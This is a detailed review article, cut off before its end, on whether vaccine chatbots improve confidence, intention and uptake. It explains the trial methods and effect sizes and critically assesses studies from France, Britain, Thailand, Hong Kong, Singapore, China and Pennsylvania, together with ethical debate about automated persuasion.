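# Chatbots for vaccine confidence: what trials show about AI conversations as a remedy for health misinformation

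## What vaccine chatbots are and how trials measure their effects

A vaccine chatbot is a computer program that answers questions about vaccination in a typed conversation, usually on a website or in a messaging app. Some only give information; others also try to persuade people to get vaccinated or to vaccinate their children. *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication* (Passanante, 2023) traces health chatbots back to ELIZA, a program from the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by matching what the user typed to prepared replies. Health services began to use chatbots much more in the mid-2010s. During the COVID-19 pandemic, with clinics overstretched and false claims about the new vaccines spreading online, health agencies and university researchers built chatbots specifically for vaccination. Several later projects concern human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and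 other cancers. Health services give the HPV vaccine mainly in adolescence, so the person with doubts is usually a parent.

These chatbots are standalone programs that people choose to open and talk to in private, unlike correction bots on social media, which reply publicly and unasked to people's claims. Leesa Lin of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, who co-authored two trials of such programs, described them in a report by the German broadcaster DW as "an accessible and judgment-free space to ask questions". The conversations can still be recorded and shared. In *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, Gretz, Toledo and colleagues (2022) released more than 8,000 real conversations with their chatbot VIRA to other researchers, after masking names, places and other identifying details.

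### Confidence, hesitancy, intention and uptake

Chatbot studies measure four different things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The World Health Organization (WHO) distinguished between them in *Understanding the behavioural and social drivers of vaccine uptake* (2022).

WHO defines vaccine confidence as the belief that vaccines work, that they are safe, and that the medical system behind them deserves trust. Trials tend to measure it a little more narrowly, by whether people agree that vaccines are important, safe and effective.

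Vaccine hesitancy is the motivational state of being undecided about getting vaccinated, or opposed to it. An older definition, in *Vaccine hesitancy* (2015), equated it with delaying or refusing an available vaccine. WHO dropped that wording because it conflated a state of mind with the behaviour that may or may not follow.

Vaccination intention is how likely people say they are to get vaccinated or to vaccinate a child, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Uptake is actual vaccination. Researchers measure uptake by asking people or by checking vaccination records. Records are better evidence because people misremember and tend to give the socially approved answer.

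Confidence, intention and uptake can change separately. A mother who doubts that the HPV vaccine is safe might put her chance of vaccinating her twelve-year-old daughter at 20 out of 100. If a chatbot persuades her that it is safe, her confidence has risen, but her intention may stay at 20 because she sees no hurry at her daughter's age. A month later, a friend's cancer diagnosis might raise her intention to 85, but her daughter remains unvaccinated because the clinic has run out of the version she wants. Uptake can also rise without intention, as when a reluctant parent signs the school's consent form because every other parent has.

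Studies have found this gap between intention and vaccination. In the survey behind *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination*, 316 of 547 health professionals intended to have a flu vaccine, but 96 of those 316 had not had one the previous season. Of the 231 who did not intend to have one, 31 had been vaccinated the previous season. The survey asked about intention and past vaccination at the same time, so it cannot show which came first, but the respondents worked in health care and presumably knew where to get a vaccine. *Uptake of the human papillomavirus vaccine in Kenya* describes many parents as "inclined abstainers". They wanted the vaccine for their daughters but did not know enough to get it, because the programme was poorly promoted.

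For this reason, the Pan American Health Organization warns immunization programmes against assuming that low uptake comes from low confidence. A chatbot can address beliefs and explain how to book an appointment, but it cannot supply vaccines to a clinic that has run out.

### One question, five kinds of chatbot

Suppose the mother asks: "Is the HPV vaccine safe for my daughter?" What happens next depends on how the program works.

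A **scripted chatbot** chooses among replies that its makers wrote in advance. In the simplest version, the user cannot type a question. She taps "Safety" on a menu, gets a paragraph on side effects, and then sees more buttons, perhaps "Can it affect fertility?" The makers have planned every path through the conversation, so they know exactly what she can read, but she cannot ask about a worry that has no button.

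A **question-matching chatbot** lets the user type freely but replies with stored text. VIRA, as Gretz and colleagues describe it, handled COVID-19 questions this way. The software first checks the message against a dictionary of abusive words, then checks whether it is something like a greeting. Next, a classifier, a language model trained to sort sentences, scores the message against 181 stored questions. To train it, the team paid online workers to rephrase the stored questions, which yielded 7,990 wordings after cleaning. If the best match passes a set threshold, the software shows one of several short answers that medical and public health experts wrote for that question. Otherwise, it shows a stock reply. The Belgian chatbot tested in *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023) works in much the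 same way, with "I do not understand" as its stock reply.

An HPV version would probably match the mother's question to "Is the vaccine safe?" and give her an expert-approved answer. The match might well leave out the words "for my daughter", and it would also leave out the daughter's asthma unless somebody had stored a question about asthma.

A **hybrid chatbot** combines scripted content with a component that interprets and answers free-form questions. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one in Hong Kong, in which a rule-based part delivered tailored messages and an AI part answered questions. With a hybrid chatbot for HPV, the mother might answer a few set questions and receive a message meant for undecided parents. If she interrupts with her safety question, the AI part answers it and the script then resumes.

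A **prompted LLM** writes a new reply to each message instead of using stored answers. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text, and developers steer it with a prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania published their full prompts for *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to "very effectively persuade parents" to vaccinate. Its first message had to mention the reason for not vaccinating that the parent had rated highest in an earlier survey. It was then to acknowledge concerns, correct mistaken beliefs and keep the language simple. Each time the parent wrote a message, the software sent the model these instructions and the whole conversation so far, then displayed the reply word for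 word.

In one unscripted sample conversation, a parent says that nobody has offered their daughter the vaccine yet, gets a list of ways to arrange it, and then asks about side effects. If a parent asks whether the vaccine is safe for a particular girl, this kind of model can address her age or her asthma. But no expert checks the reply before the parent reads it, and its facts come from whatever the model learned in training.

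An **LLM with retrieval** draws on chosen documents as well. The software searches a collection for relevant passages, adds them to the prompt, and has the model base its answer on them. For the safety question, it might find one passage on common side effects and another on long-term monitoring. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 in this way to a database of expert-checked material from Chinese health authorities. The system in *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation (SIV-ChatGPT)* applies the method to flu vaccination. Retrieval gives developers more control over the sources than over the wording, so the model can still overstate a passage, and it can also repeat errors in the collection.

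Passanante found only six distinct vaccine chatbots whose effects had been evaluated in papers published before August 2022. One could compose its own sentences. Two were "Wizard of Oz" set-ups, in which a hidden person played the part of the machine. Findings from that period are therefore mostly about prepared text, and it is doubtful how far they apply to LLMs.

### How a trial works

People who seek out a vaccine chatbot probably differ from people who do not, so comparing users with non-users is a poor way to measure the chatbot's effect. If a study instead questions users before and after, with no control group, a change in their answers might come from that week's news or from a wish to please the researchers. *Efficacy, Usability, and Acceptability of a Chatbot for Promoting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Luk, Lui and Wang, 2022) reports a pilot of this kind.

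Randomization deals with both problems. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, even in traits that nobody measured. They usually assign individuals, but Hou and colleagues assigned whole school classes, which makes parents in different groups less likely to share information. Assigning classes also reduces statistical power, because parents in one class resemble each other and each additional parent adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of parents per class and ICC (the intracluster correlation) measures the resemblance. With 11 parents per class and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.5, so the trial needs 50% more parents.

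The comparator is what the control group receives, and it determines what the trial can show. A trial can test whether the chatbot has any effect by comparing it with no intervention, or whether it adds to what the local health service already does by comparing it with usual care. An official leaflet is a harder test, since a leaflet costs almost nothing to hand out. Sehgal and colleagues used both a no-message group and a group that read government HPV pages of roughly 600 to 700 words. They kept the pages on screen for at least three minutes, the same minimum as for the chatbot conversation, to reduce the risk of mistaking the effect of extra time on the subject for an effect of the chatbot. The control group in the Hong Kong pneumococcal trial also had a chatbot, but with standard content and no live answers.

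Preregistration means filing a public plan that states the main outcome and the analysis before collecting data. It keeps researchers from measuring many outcomes and emphasizing only the one that worked. Researchers sometimes still change their plans. Sehgal and colleagues had planned to exclude people who failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast, but they kept all 1,297 participants in the main analysis. They disclosed the change and also reported results for a stricter sample, so readers can check whether the change affected the findings.

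In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers compare everyone by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the chatbot. They count even a parent who closed the window after ten seconds, because parents who finish the conversation were probably more favorable to vaccines to begin with. Counting only those parents would bring back the bias that randomization removed.

Attrition, the loss of participants between randomization and measurement, can also bias the results. If a chatbot irritates the firmest sceptics and they leave, the average intention to vaccinate rises among those who remain, even if nobody has changed their mind. In the Pennsylvania trial, the first measurement after the intervention was missing for about 10% of the no-message group and 19% of each chatbot group. The team estimated the missing values by multiple imputation, in which software predicts plausible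 values from each person's recorded data, repeats this (here 50 times) and pools the results. This works only if the recorded data capture why people left, which nobody can fully verify.

The label a trial gives its analysis is not always reliable. Hou and colleagues call their analysis intention-to-treat, yet it leaves out 633 of the 3,304 parents they randomized. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023) lost a far larger share of its participants, enrolling 2,045 people and analysing 748.

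### Reading the numbers

One trial may rate intention from 0 to 100 and another from 1 to 5. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of chatbot group − mean of control group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

For two groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. In an invented example, the chatbot group averages 46 out of 100 on intention after a trial, with a standard deviation of 30, and the control group averages 38, with a standard deviation of 34. The pooled standard deviation is √((30² + 34²) ÷ 2), or about 32, so d = 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25.

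As a rule of thumb, the psychologist Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels describe the size of a difference relative to the spread of scores, not whether anyone gets vaccinated. Because d is based on averages, it also doesn't show how many people changed. An average gain of 8 points could mean that every parent's score rose by 8, or that one in ten rose by 80 and the rest stayed the same. Trials normally report d with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the range includes zero, the trial has not clearly shown a difference.

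The value of d also depends on which standard deviation researchers use. Sehgal and colleagues divided by the spread left over after adjusting for each parent's intention before the trial. Earlier answers predict later ones well, so this spread is smaller and d is larger. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.8 between the earlier and later answers would shrink the spread from 32 to 32 × √(1 − 0.8²), about 19, and the same 8 points would give a d of 0.42 instead of 0.25. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing 0.42 from one trial with 0.25 from another could infer a difference that isn't there. Comparing points on the original scale is often safer.

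Trials need other measures for uptake, because a child either has the vaccine or does not. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 parents in each group, 10 parents in the control group and 30 in the chatbot group vaccinate their daughters. The relative effect is 30 ÷ 10, so parents offered the chatbot are three times as likely to vaccinate. The absolute effect is 3% minus 1%, or 2 percentage points, so a health service would have to offer the chatbot to 50 parents to gain one extra vaccination. In the chatbot group, 970 of the 1,000 daughters would still be unvaccinated.

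A different programme might raise uptake from 60% to 66%. The relative increase would be only 10%, but the programme would add 60 vaccinations per 1,000 parents, compared with the chatbot's 20. Relative increases look largest when very few people in the control group got vaccinated, which is common in trials that last only a few weeks.

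## Four views of what vaccine chatbots can do

People who build, test or criticize vaccine chatbots disagree about how well they work and, in part, about what they are for. Some want chatbots to change minds, while others want them to get people to a clinic. A team at the University of Pennsylvania asks what chatbots add to health agencies' existing leaflets. Several communication researchers and ethicists worry about automated persuasion whether or not it succeeds.

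### Answering each person's own doubts

The most optimistic view comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, argue with people about a conspiracy theory each person believed, and on average their belief weakened. Costello explained such beliefs simply in MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024): "much of the time, people just didn't have the right information". Psychologists had mostly explained them by the needs they satisfy, which would make argument nearly pointless.

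Rand says they lacked it because believers in the same theory hold it for different reasons. Someone who thinks 9/11 was an inside job may argue that burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel. Most people who reject the theory could not answer that on the spot. The answer, Rand told The Wall Street Journal, is that steel does not have to melt for a building to fall, and at 1,100 degrees it has lost about half its strength. In a conversation, the believer makes the steel argument and the model answers it. Before this technology, Pennycook said in Popular Science's *How an AI 'debunkbot' can change a conspiracy theorist's mind*, "it was not straightforward to know exactly what we needed to debunk". Costello adds, in Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026), that the model is tireless, which helps when the exchange turns into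 an argument.

Parents' doubts about vaccines vary too. One fears that the HPV vaccine causes infertility, while another thinks twelve is too young. A model can discuss these worries with thousands of parents at once, while a nurse can talk to only one at a time. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, Xu and colleagues applied the method to HPV using GPT-4 Turbo without special training. They describe it as a possible way to raise vaccination intentions "at scale". Xiaoli Nan, a communication professor, is using a $2.8 million federal grant to build an HPV chatbot on the same principle. It will adapt to each parent's communication style as well as their concerns, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence*.

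Costello himself called the method "not a miracle cure" in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). The results for conspiracy theories also may not carry over to vaccines. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are particularly vulnerable to evidence because most of them are so implausible. But a parent who worries about side effects is right that vaccines have some, and a parent who would rather wait a year may not have any facts wrong. It is harder to see what single piece of evidence would change these parents' minds.

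### A bridge to the clinic

Leesa Lin, Zhiyuan Hou and Heidi Larson, who worked together on the Chinese school trial, see chatbots as a way to help parents who have questions and nobody convenient to ask. Hou and colleagues point out that conservative sexual norms in China make it hard to talk openly about sexual health, and that rural families have less access to health information. Lin said in DW's *Can chatting to AI increase vaccination rates?* (2025) that chatbots are "especially useful in under-resourced or remote settings". Larson, who founded the Vaccine Confidence Project at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), described the appeal as a "scalable, trusted solution to public questions about vaccines" in LSHTM's *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*.

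People who see the chatbot as a bridge to health services hope it will lead to a next step, such as a call to a doctor or a booking. Many of the questions that parents typed in the Chinese trial were practical ones about price, scheduling and availability. A mother who learns that her daughter is eligible, and where to go, might phone the clinic that afternoon without being any more convinced about the vaccine. Hou and colleagues report roughly this pattern. Parents with the chatbot consulted health workers and made bookings more often than the control group, but their confidence and willingness to vaccinate did not rise significantly more. This fits the view that chatbots connect parents to services better than it fits the view that they persuade through debate, although the trial does not show which part of the chatbot led parents to act.

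Zixin Wang and colleagues in Hong Kong have worked out the reasoning in more detail. Their chatbot, described in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, follows the stage of change model, a theory that people move from having no intention to act, through thinking about it and preparing, to acting and keeping it up. The chatbot starts each monthly session by asking users whether they intend to get the vaccine in the next year and whether they plan to get it in the next month.

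People who don't intend to get the vaccine see a video in which a doctor explains how dangerous pneumococcal disease is at their age. People who intend to get it but have no plans for the coming month see a different video, in which the doctor discusses safety, and older people who have had the vaccine describe its mild side effects. Those who do have plans tell the chatbot which district they live in. It then lists nearby hospitals that offer the vaccine free, with their opening hours, and asks them to tick when and where they will go.

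On this view, someone who has already decided to get vaccinated needs to know where to go more than they need another argument. Earlier trials had found that phone calls from nurses or volunteers, and home visits by nurses, raised uptake among older people, but these take a lot of staff time. Wang and colleagues want something a health service could afford to keep running. The chatbot doesn't have to be an LLM, since theirs finds answers by matching keywords against a database.

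The Chinese team acknowledges the limits of chatbots. According to LSHTM's account, cost, long waits and uneven access often influence parents more than hesitancy does. Families in most of China pay for the HPV vaccine themselves, at $48 a dose for a Chinese-made version or $183 for the imported one that covers more types of the virus. A chatbot can tell parents about the cheaper version, but some will not be able to afford that either.

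### What a chatbot adds to a leaflet

"Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," says Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author of the Pennsylvania trial, in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). An agency considering buying a chatbot needs to know what it would add to the agency's existing web pages and leaflets. Neil Sehgal, the first author, says a weak comparator would have made it easy to get a positive result. The team found no advantage for the chatbot over government web pages.

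Sehgal and colleagues attribute the better results of other trials partly to design. In an earlier American trial by Xu and colleagues, parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and they answered the final questions in the same sitting. The control group in the Chinese trial had no comparable reading material. The Hong Kong chatbot was one part of a structured service, so its results are weak evidence of what a single short conversation with an LLM can do.

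This criticism is strong against the claim that conversation persuades better than text, but weaker against using the Chinese trial as a guide to policy. Sehgal and colleagues say that trial's control group received no intervention, but Hou and colleagues define its usual care as the HPV promotion already going on locally. If parents would otherwise have had that promotion, the trial offers a reasonable comparison for a health official in Anhui deciding whether to add the chatbot.

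Alison Buttenheim, a professor of nursing and health policy on the Pennsylvania team, says that "vaccination is more than a communication problem." A parent who has changed their mind still has to make an appointment, find the time and perhaps see a paediatrician. Sehgal and colleagues cite a study of bowel cancer screening in which an LLM chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but had no effect on their intentions to have a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange. If vaccination is similar, chatbots will help most when people face few other obstacles to getting vaccinated.

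The team would still keep chatbots as a supplement, especially for answering questions. Sehgal also concedes that the minimum reading time may have favored the web pages. Many parents might not read for that long at home, though they might not open a chatbot either.

### Persuasion as a hazard

Average effects reveal little about the people a chatbot fails to persuade. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, reexamined the transcripts of the conspiracy experiment and found that some of these people were furious. "I can't argue with a computer," one wrote. Their original beliefs may have hardened, though Wardle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how often this happens. They may also come away distrusting chatbots in general, which would be a problem for any health service that later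 relies on one.

Wardle and colleagues have doubts about the successes too. Some people may change their minds because the chatbot seems to know everything, in which case the experiment has measured deference more than the quality of the chatbot's arguments. They call for an independent board to consider whether researchers should be trying to persuade people on a given topic at all. They also want stricter rules for sharing transcripts, since people disclose personal details in these conversations that can identify them even without a name.

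Consent is another problem. An essay on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics compares a lack of disclosure to boarding a train for Cambridge in the belief that it is going to Oxford. The passenger chose to board but did not choose the destination. A parent who opens a chatbot for neutral information is in much the same position if its developers have told it to persuade her. Developers do write such instructions, as the Pennsylvania prompt shows, although the parents in that trial had agreed to take part in a study. An essay in To Vima argues more broadly that the same techniques can "empower or exploit", depending on who controls the system, what they want and whether people have really consented.

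It matters who controls a chatbot because the same method can be used to promote any message. Project Syndicate's *The Threat of Persuasive AI* warns that such systems could persuade "on behalf of any person or entity", and that labelling them as AI would do very little to protect people. An official chatbot may also be unreliable. The physician Céline Gounder asked the US government's chatbot about vaccines and autism, and reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some things right and others wrong.

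In a poll by the health research organization KFF, Americans who regularly ask chatbots for health advice were more likely to believe false claims about vaccines (dpa-AFX, *KFF Poll Finds AI Health Chatbot Users More Likely To Believe Vaccine Myths*, 2026). This is weak evidence that chatbots do harm, because people who distrust doctors may be more likely both to consult a chatbot and to believe the claims.

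### Where the views are compatible

These positions overlap more than the quotations suggest. Lyle Ungar, another member of the Pennsylvania team, told Penn Engineering that a chatbot "might be more useful if it's paired with other functions". The team hopes to test chatbots that help book appointments, send reminders and liaise with clinicians, which is close to what Lin and Wang have in mind. The optimists also accept that there are risks. Costello, Pennycook and Rand warn that chatbots could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, and Lin lists misinformation and overreliance.

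Rand's explanation makes the Pennsylvania result less surprising. He thinks a chatbot's effect comes mostly from the facts it gives, and if so, a page with the right facts should achieve much of what a conversation does. Tailoring ought to matter most when people's doubts differ widely. Doubts about the HPV vaccine may be fairly alike, since the great majority of parents who used the Chinese chatbot asked about safety and side effects, which any decent leaflet covers.

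How much to fear manipulation depends partly on which view of persuasion is right, because the better tailored conversations persuade, the more dangerous they are when misused. Wrong answers and lack of consent are problems even if chatbots persuade no better than a web page.

### Where they part

Evidence could at least narrow six remaining disagreements. On some of them, a camp has made no explicit prediction, but its reasoning implies one.

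1. Effect against a leaflet. If tailoring is what counts, a chatbot should beat a general leaflet, above all among people with unusual doubts. Guntuku's team expects little or no advantage over a well-written one. On Lin's reasoning the gain lies in practical help, so a trial that measures only opinions could miss it.

2. Duration. Costello and his co-authors expect a change of mind to last, as it did in their own experiment, because people have learned something new. The Pennsylvania team expects the effect of one short conversation to fade. Fading would matter less to Lin or Wang, provided people book before it happens.

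3. Uptake. Lin, Hou and Wang predict more vaccinations. Buttenheim predicts few or none from conversation alone, while cost, time and access stay as they are. Xu and colleagues claim an effect only on intentions. For critics who stress consent, higher uptake would not show that people had chosen freely.

4. Source of the effect. Rand credits facts, so a friendly chatbot without them should fail. Wang's design implies that removing the hospital list and the planning step would cost vaccinations. Wardle and colleagues think much depends on what users believe about the machine, in which case the same words should persuade some people and annoy others.

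5. Accuracy. Xu and colleagues trust a general-purpose model to get the facts right without special training. Lin thinks chatbots need careful development and monitoring. Critics expect errors to get through, and they expect the answers to reflect the wishes of whoever runs the system.

6. Misuse. If facts are what persuade, a chatbot arguing against vaccines should be at a disadvantage, unless it can invent facts that users don't check. The Project Syndicate warning assumes no such disadvantage. The Pennsylvania result suggests a more modest danger, with a hostile chatbot persuading about as well as a hostile web page, but that trial tested only encouragement to vaccinate.

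## Do chatbots raise vaccine confidence at all?

Most of these disputes assume that talking to a chatbot can change what people think about vaccines. The most relevant randomized trials were about COVID-19 vaccines, and nearly all of them used chatbots with prewritten answers. On average, they suggest that chatbots modestly improve attitudes toward vaccines, but the effect on intentions to get vaccinated is uncertain. Several of the trials are weak, though, and in one of them some groups of users ended up more doubtful about vaccines than people who had no chatbot.

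### The French experiment

Small-group discussion changes more minds than a leaflet does, probably because somebody is there to answer objections. In *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines*, Altay, Hacquin and colleagues (2021) tried to get some of the same benefit from a scripted chatbot. They surveyed people in France about why they would or would not get vaccinated, wrote answers to the most common questions, and had vaccination experts check the answers.

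The finished chatbot held 51 questions and answers. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of the experiment, *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact on COVID-19 Vaccines*, the chatbot opened with a choice of six questions, such as whether the vaccines were safe. Each answer led to follow-up questions on points it might have left unanswered. At any stage, users could select "Why should I trust you?" to learn who the researchers and their funders were.

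In late December 2020, the team randomly assigned 701 people to this chatbot or to a 93-word text on how vaccines work. Chatbot users could chat for as long as they liked, and half spent between 5 and 12 minutes. Before the conversation, 145 of 338 users had a positive attitude to the vaccines, and afterwards 199 did. The number who said they would refuse vaccination fell from 123 to 99.

CNRS's *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, an announcement from the French national research organization, reports a 37% relative rise in positive attitudes and a 20% relative fall in refusal. In percentage points, positive attitudes rose by 16 (from 43% to 59%) and refusal fell by 7 (from 36% to 29%), while the control group hardly changed. The regression coefficients were 0.23 for attitudes and 0.12 for intentions, but these are not values of Cohen's d, so they can't be compared directly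 with other trials' effect sizes. The improvement also held among the third of participants who were most negative at the start. However, the participants were younger and better educated than the French population.

One to two weeks later, the two groups no longer differed significantly in attitudes or intentions. Altay and colleagues suggest that the chatbot users may have kept their gains while the control group caught up, since the French media were covering the vaccination campaign intensively by then. Alternatively, the chatbot users may have gone back to their old views, after which the news improved both groups' views equally. The team leans towards the first explanation but acknowledges that the data can't show which is right. Either way, the practical result for a French health agency in January 2021 was much the same, because people who had used the chatbot were no longer measurably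 more willing to get vaccinated than people who had read 93 words.

Of the chatbot users, 45% reported that they had since tried to persuade other people about the vaccines, and most of those had used information from the chatbot. CNRS says they urged others to get vaccinated. The Communication Initiative says they argued for their own position on the vaccines, so some may have argued against them.

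The team included the 93-word text so that the controls, too, would feel some pressure to please the researchers, not as a serious alternative to the chatbot. The chatbot users got far more information than the controls, probably spent longer on it and could find out who had written it. Any of these differences might explain the result, even if the conversation itself had no effect.

Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, tested this with 716 British adults, of whom 479 had said they were against COVID-19 vaccines and 237 had said they were neutral. They translated and updated the French answers and arranged them as 20 question-and-answer dialogues of 200 to 500 words each. One group chose which four dialogues to read, while the other got four at random. Both groups first read a note on who the researchers were and why they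 had no stake in the vaccines. The share who said they would refuse vaccination fell from 53% to 44%, about the same change as in France. Choosing the dialogues made no difference, though refusals fell slightly further among people who had no choice (from 189 to 150) than among those who did (from 194 to 167).

Everyone read the dialogues, so the study can't show how many of these people would have changed their answers anyway. Brand and Stafford considered regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for extreme answers to give more average ones the next time. They think it an unlikely explanation, because participants who were against the vaccines changed less than neutral ones. It is harder to rule out that some people changed their answers out of politeness towards the researchers. Most of the shifts were also small. Of the 93 people who moved towards vaccination, 62 went only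 from "no" to "undecided", and 6 went all the way from "no" to "yes".

The French result is therefore probably valid evidence that a few minutes with clear, well-sourced answers improve people's attitudes for a while, but it is poor evidence that the answers have to come from a chatbot.

### Three places, five groups

The trials in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore were more ambitious, and their results are much harder to interpret. From February to June 2022, Lee and colleagues recruited parents of unvaccinated children in all three places. In Thailand and Hong Kong they also recruited adults whose elderly parents or grandparents were unvaccinated or, in Hong Kong, had delayed vaccination until the government announced a vaccine pass. The elderly relatives did not take part.

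Half of the participants were asked to use a chatbot for up to a week, and the control group got no chatbot. In Thailand the chatbot was ChatSure, which the health ministry and its partners already ran on Facebook Messenger. In Hong Kong and Singapore it was a new chatbot on WhatsApp. Both let people browse common questions or type their own. To collect a reward of less than $15, chatbot users had to exchange at least ten messages about COVID-19 vaccines and send in screenshots.

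Everyone answered the same questions before and after, and the team recorded whether each answer had improved, stayed the same or got worse. A parent who went from "strongly agree" to "agree" that vaccines are safe counts as having got worse, the same as one who went from "agree" to "strongly disagree". The table lists every main outcome on which chatbot users and controls differed significantly in the simple comparison.

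| Group (chatbot users / controls analysed) | Statement or question | Got worse: chatbot | Got worse: control | Improved: chatbot | Improved: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai parents (69 / 65) | Vaccines are effective | 4% | 17% | 28% | 34% |
| Thai parents | Effective regardless of manufacturer | 14% | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Thai parents | Effective against all variants | 9% | 48% | 28% | 23% |
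| Hong Kong parents (90 / 109) | Child has had, or will have, the vaccine | 26% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| Singapore parents (45 / 50) | Vaccines are safe | 29% | 10% | 24% | 22% |
| Thai relatives of older people (59 / 73) | Effective in reducing severe illness | 12% | 21% | 27% | 42% |

The fifth group, relatives of older people in Hong Kong, had no significant differences. LSHTM's *Mixed effectiveness of chatbots in increasing COVID-19 vaccine confidence in Asia* (2023) concludes that using the chatbots for a week did not improve confidence overall.

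Among Thai parents, the chatbot seems to have prevented losses of confidence more than it produced gains. About as many controls as chatbot users became more confident, but far more controls became less confident. The result therefore depends heavily on the controls, and oddly, more than half of them lost confidence on one question over about a week in which the researchers had shown them nothing. For the Thai relatives of older people, Lee and colleagues write that more chatbot users than controls lost confidence, but by their own figures fewer did (7 of 59 users against 15 of 73 controls). Fewer users gained confidence too, so the main difference is that more users did not change.

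Of the 2,045 people randomized, the analysis included only the 748 who completed what the trial asked of them (a per-protocol analysis). Controls only had to fill in a second questionnaire, while chatbot users also had to hold a conversation and prove they had done so. The people who stayed in the two groups may therefore differ in patience, need for the reward or worry about vaccines. Lee and colleagues found that the remaining groups were mostly comparable in recorded characteristics, but could not check unrecorded ones.

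Dropouts could have distorted the results in either direction. Losing sceptics in Thailand would make ChatSure look more helpful than it was. If relaxed parents in Singapore lost interest and mainly worried ones kept asking questions, the chatbot there would look more harmful than it was.

The numbers are also very small. The team wanted 250 people in each group, but vaccination surged with the Omicron wave and new government mandates, leaving few unvaccinated families to recruit. In Singapore, 13 of 45 chatbot users lost confidence, compared with 5 of 50 controls. At the controls' rate, four or five chatbot users would have lost confidence, so the finding depends on eight or nine parents.

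The main outcomes across the five groups amount to 34 separate comparisons, six of which were statistically significant. At the usual threshold, about one in 20 comparisons looks significant when there is no real effect, so one or two of the 34 would probably have looked significant even if the chatbots had done nothing. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Only two results remain significant after it, those on manufacturers and on variants among Thai parents, while the losses in Hong Kong and Singapore do not. This helps the case for ChatSure somewhat, but the correction does not address the problem of missing participants. The protocol also became public only on 22 July 2022, three weeks after the trials ended, so it was not a public commitment to particular outcomes made in advance.

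A second analysis, which weighted participants to match the local population and adjusted for their characteristics, produced some very different results. Among Hong Kong relatives of older people, 24% of chatbot users and 20% of controls became more willing to have their relative vaccinated. After weighting and adjustment, the chatbot users had more than three times the odds of a more favourable answer. In the same analysis, Thai parents who used the chatbot gained confidence in the vaccines but were less likely than controls to become more willing to vaccinate their child. Weighting was reasonable because Filipinos and Indonesians were overrepresented in the Hong Kong and Singapore samples, but in samples this small it can let a handful of people strongly affect the results.

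Lee and colleagues also conclude that the chatbots worked better for ethnic minorities and people without a college education. But their models seem to combine chatbot users and controls. If so, the figures show who gained confidence whether or not they used a chatbot. The group of parents in Thailand also included only nine people who were not Thai.

Chatbots might still make some people more hesitant, although Passanante's review of earlier vaccine chatbots found no such backfire effects, according to The Communication Initiative's summary. Lee and colleagues speculate that some parents may have first encountered a rumour or safety concern in the chatbot, which had a category of content debunking false claims. Other researchers have looked for this kind of effect without finding it. A larger trial could test the idea by asking parents beforehand which rumours they had heard.

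### Five weeks of motivational interviewing

A later trial in Hong Kong kept more of its participants and followed them for longer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, built a chatbot around motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing. The trial's 177 adults counted as hesitant because they were unvaccinated against COVID-19 or had got a vaccine only because of a mandate. All but 5 were in the second group, and 139 had had three doses.

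The 91 people in the chatbot group took a five-week online course, with one module of about an hour each week. The subjects ranged from basic facts about the virus to vaccine myths and the Hong Kong government's efforts. To unlock the next module, they had to score over 80% on a quiz and finish a conversation with the chatbot, Auricle, which followed a programmed structure but interpreted what people typed. The 86 controls got weekly WhatsApp messages with links to government web pages on similar subjects, and also took quizzes. This made it harder for the chatbot group to outperform the controls than in France, where controls were given 93 words, or in the three-site trials, where they were given no material.

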